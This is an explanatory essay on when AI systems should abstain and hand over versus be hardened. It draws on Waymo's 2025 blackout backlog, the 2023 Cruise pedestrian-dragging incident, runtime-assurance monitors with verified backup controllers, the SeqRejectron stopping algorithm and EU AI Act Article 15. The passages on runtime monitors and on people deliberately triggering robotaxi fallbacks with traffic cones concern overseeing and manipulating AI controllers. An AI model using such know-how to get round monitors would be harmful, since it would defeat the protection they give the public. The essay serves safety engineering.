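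Waymo's driverless taxis can request help from remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the remote operator advises on the safest action without taking control, and the car then typically proceeds. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first.

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), 130,000 customers lost power at one point. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed and some responses were delayed. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met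 a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes cars stopping where they were or pulling over with their hazard lights on, some blocking intersections. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded a single junction and his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, and suspended the service until Sunday evening.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 people each answer two questions a minute, so together they can handle 40. On a normal day, with 10 questions a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Each car's uncertainty may be the same as before, but *D* has grown from a brief pause to a blocked junction. The stopped cars also hold up other traffic, which may lead to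 more questions.

A company that plans for the average day will therefore have too little capacity when it is needed most. Waymo said it had adopted the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. It promised better emergency procedures and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This second change is closer to hardening than to abstention, because it helps the cars handle outages better and rely less on the fallback.

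Stopping caused further trouble in 2026. In July, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A stop that drains the battery is safe only for a limited time. In November, several robotaxis caused traffic jams when they couldn't get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, Waymo announced a pause before the next storms arrived (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). Pausing in advance leaves plenty of time to hand over and keeps cars in depots, where they don't block anyone, but passengers lose the service even if the streets stay dry.

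### When the fallback does the damage

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact to the side of the car. The car was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, so it began this minimal-risk manoeuvre. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped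 funding its robotaxi work a year later.

Waymo's cars did harm by staying where they were during the San Francisco power cut, and the Cruise car did harm by moving, so no fixed fallback would have been right in both situations. The Cruise car had to perceive what was under it to choose correctly, so its fallback needed robust perception as much as its ordinary driving did.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

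Engineers who build aircraft and robots can use a stricter kind of fallback called runtime assurance. A learned controller steers until a monitor detects a safety risk, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. The learned controller can be too complex to verify, because the proof of safety depends only on the monitor and the backup. Lui Sha and colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

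The monitor doesn't have to recognise unusual inputs. It has to guarantee that the backup can still keep the system safe even if the learned controller does the worst it can before the next check. Take a vehicle that must not hit a wall. Its speed is *v*, its distance from the wall is *d*, its strongest acceleration is *a*, and the backup controller can brake at a rate *b*. If the monitor checks every Δ seconds, it can leave the learned controller in charge only when

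*d* > *v*Δ + *a*Δ²/2 + (*v* + *a*Δ)²/(2*b*).

The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers before the next check if it accelerates as hard as it can. The last term is the braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres per second, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, a monitor that checks ten times a second must step in at 42.8 metres. If it checks only once a second, it must step in at 69.4 metres. Any delay in switching has the same effect as a slower check, and any error in the measured distance increases the margin needed.

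The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014, although it guards against the pilot's errors instead of a learned controller's. It keeps calculating whether an automatic climb would still clear the ground, and takes control at the last moment. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Waiting that long keeps false alarms low, and pilots might switch off a system that interrupted them often.

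The guarantee depends on accurate measurements. If a learned vision system misses a pedestrian, the monitor may classify every action as safe. Independent sensors such as radar can help, but without them the vision system has to be robust. The method also needs a backup that can keep the system safe in any state where the backup might take over. Braking, for example, can keep a car from hitting a wall, but not from being hit by a lorry close behind.

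### Learning when to hand over

Runtime assurance needs equations for how the system moves. Where engineers don't have them, they can try to learn a stopping rule from examples. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron from single inputs to sequences of actions. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns from two kinds of recording. Some show an expert's actions in a familiar environment. The others show only what happened when the expert acted in a new one, like dashcam footage that doesn't record the steering.

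1. It keeps every candidate policy (a rule for choosing actions) that matches the expert's actions in all the familiar recordings.
2. It picks one of these policies to act.
3. It uses the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of the others as validators.
4. It acts while all the validators agree with the chosen policy, and stops at the first disagreement.

The expert's policy is among those that survive the first step, so the risk is that the chosen policy departs from it before any validator disagrees. A few validators make this rare. If someone draws *K* validators and one more policy at random from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy. The extra policy therefore disagrees before all the validators at most one time in *K* + 1, or 5% of the time with 19 validators. Goel and colleagues used a result from game theory to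 extend this to every surviving policy, including the expert's.

The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task. If Rejectron were run separately at each step, the amount of data needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. The guarantee is still loose for realistic amounts of data. With a million candidate policies, 100,000 recordings of each kind and a 1% chance that the guarantee fails, the system could stop on up to 6% of familiar trips. In the new environment, the extra loss before it stops could reach 25% of the maximum possible loss for a trip. With ten million recordings of each kind, these limits fall to 0.6% and 2.4%.

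This version counts costs only up to the moment of stopping, so a car that stops in the fast lane does as well as one that stops at the kerb. Goel and colleagues therefore also analysed a "switched" policy, in which the expert takes over and finishes the trip, and compared its total cost with that of an expert who drove the whole way. A small difference means that the expert could recover from the situation the learner left. This is much closer to what a passenger needs, but it assumes that the expert takes over instantly. That assumption fails if a driver needs ten seconds to respond or a remote worker has 600 cars waiting.

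Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. The policy learned from 30 flights without wind, and the new environment had a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. With a suitable threshold and three validators, the system rarely handed over in still conditions but did so reliably in the wind. They tried a range of thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show how to pick a good one in advance.

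Stopping halfway is easier for a language model that is only reasoning, because an unfinished line of reasoning does no harm. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model applies a rule much like Chow's as it works, abstaining as soon as the expected reward from continuing falls below the reward for abstaining. An agent halfway through moving a company's customer records is more like the car, because stopping could leave some records in each system. Its designers can make abstention safer by having it work in small steps that it can undo.

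### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act lets developers choose between these approaches. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans" (European Commission, *Article 15*). A fail-safe plan is therefore one permitted method, but not required.

A separate paragraph of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, with measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, among other attacks. A developer could plausibly comply by hardening the model, by adding a detector and a safe fallback, or by doing both. The article doesn't set a minimum for robust accuracy or a maximum for false alarms.

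None of this applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as employment and credit assessment. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the start is now August 2, 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example, so the later date should cover most AI for reading scans. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only after a significant design change, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law, and Article 15 doesn't bind their makers directly.

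### Where hardening has to carry the load

Abstention is the safer choice when an error does far more harm than a delay and the fallback is safe, has spare capacity and can take over in time. Swedish breast screening meets all these conditions. A radiologist reads every scan anyway, and the hospital controls how many scans get a second reading. A robotaxi on a quiet street usually meets them, but not when a power cut affects the whole fleet.

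Even with more staff and a better detector, the model still has to be robust enough to drive between the flag and the handover, which on a motorway can mean half a kilometre. It also has to handle any foreseeable event that would make many systems abstain at once, such as a power cut or a flood, because no company will keep enough people on duty for the worst day. Any perception the fallback relies on must also be made robust or be checked by a separate sensor.

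People can deliberately trigger a self-driving car's fallback, just as they can trigger a chatbot's filter. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled Waymo and Cruise cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars cautiously stayed where they were, as the activists intended. A more sensitive detector would have made the cars easier to disable. A car that could recognise the cone as a prank and move to the kerb before stopping would at least have cleared the road.

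Some places have no fallback. A clinic without a radiologist gains little from a system that refers a third of its scans to one, unless the clinic can send those scans elsewhere and get an answer in time to treat the patient. If it can't, *q* is whatever the clinic's staff would achieve alone, and the best use of money may be a model that gets more of the difficult scans right.
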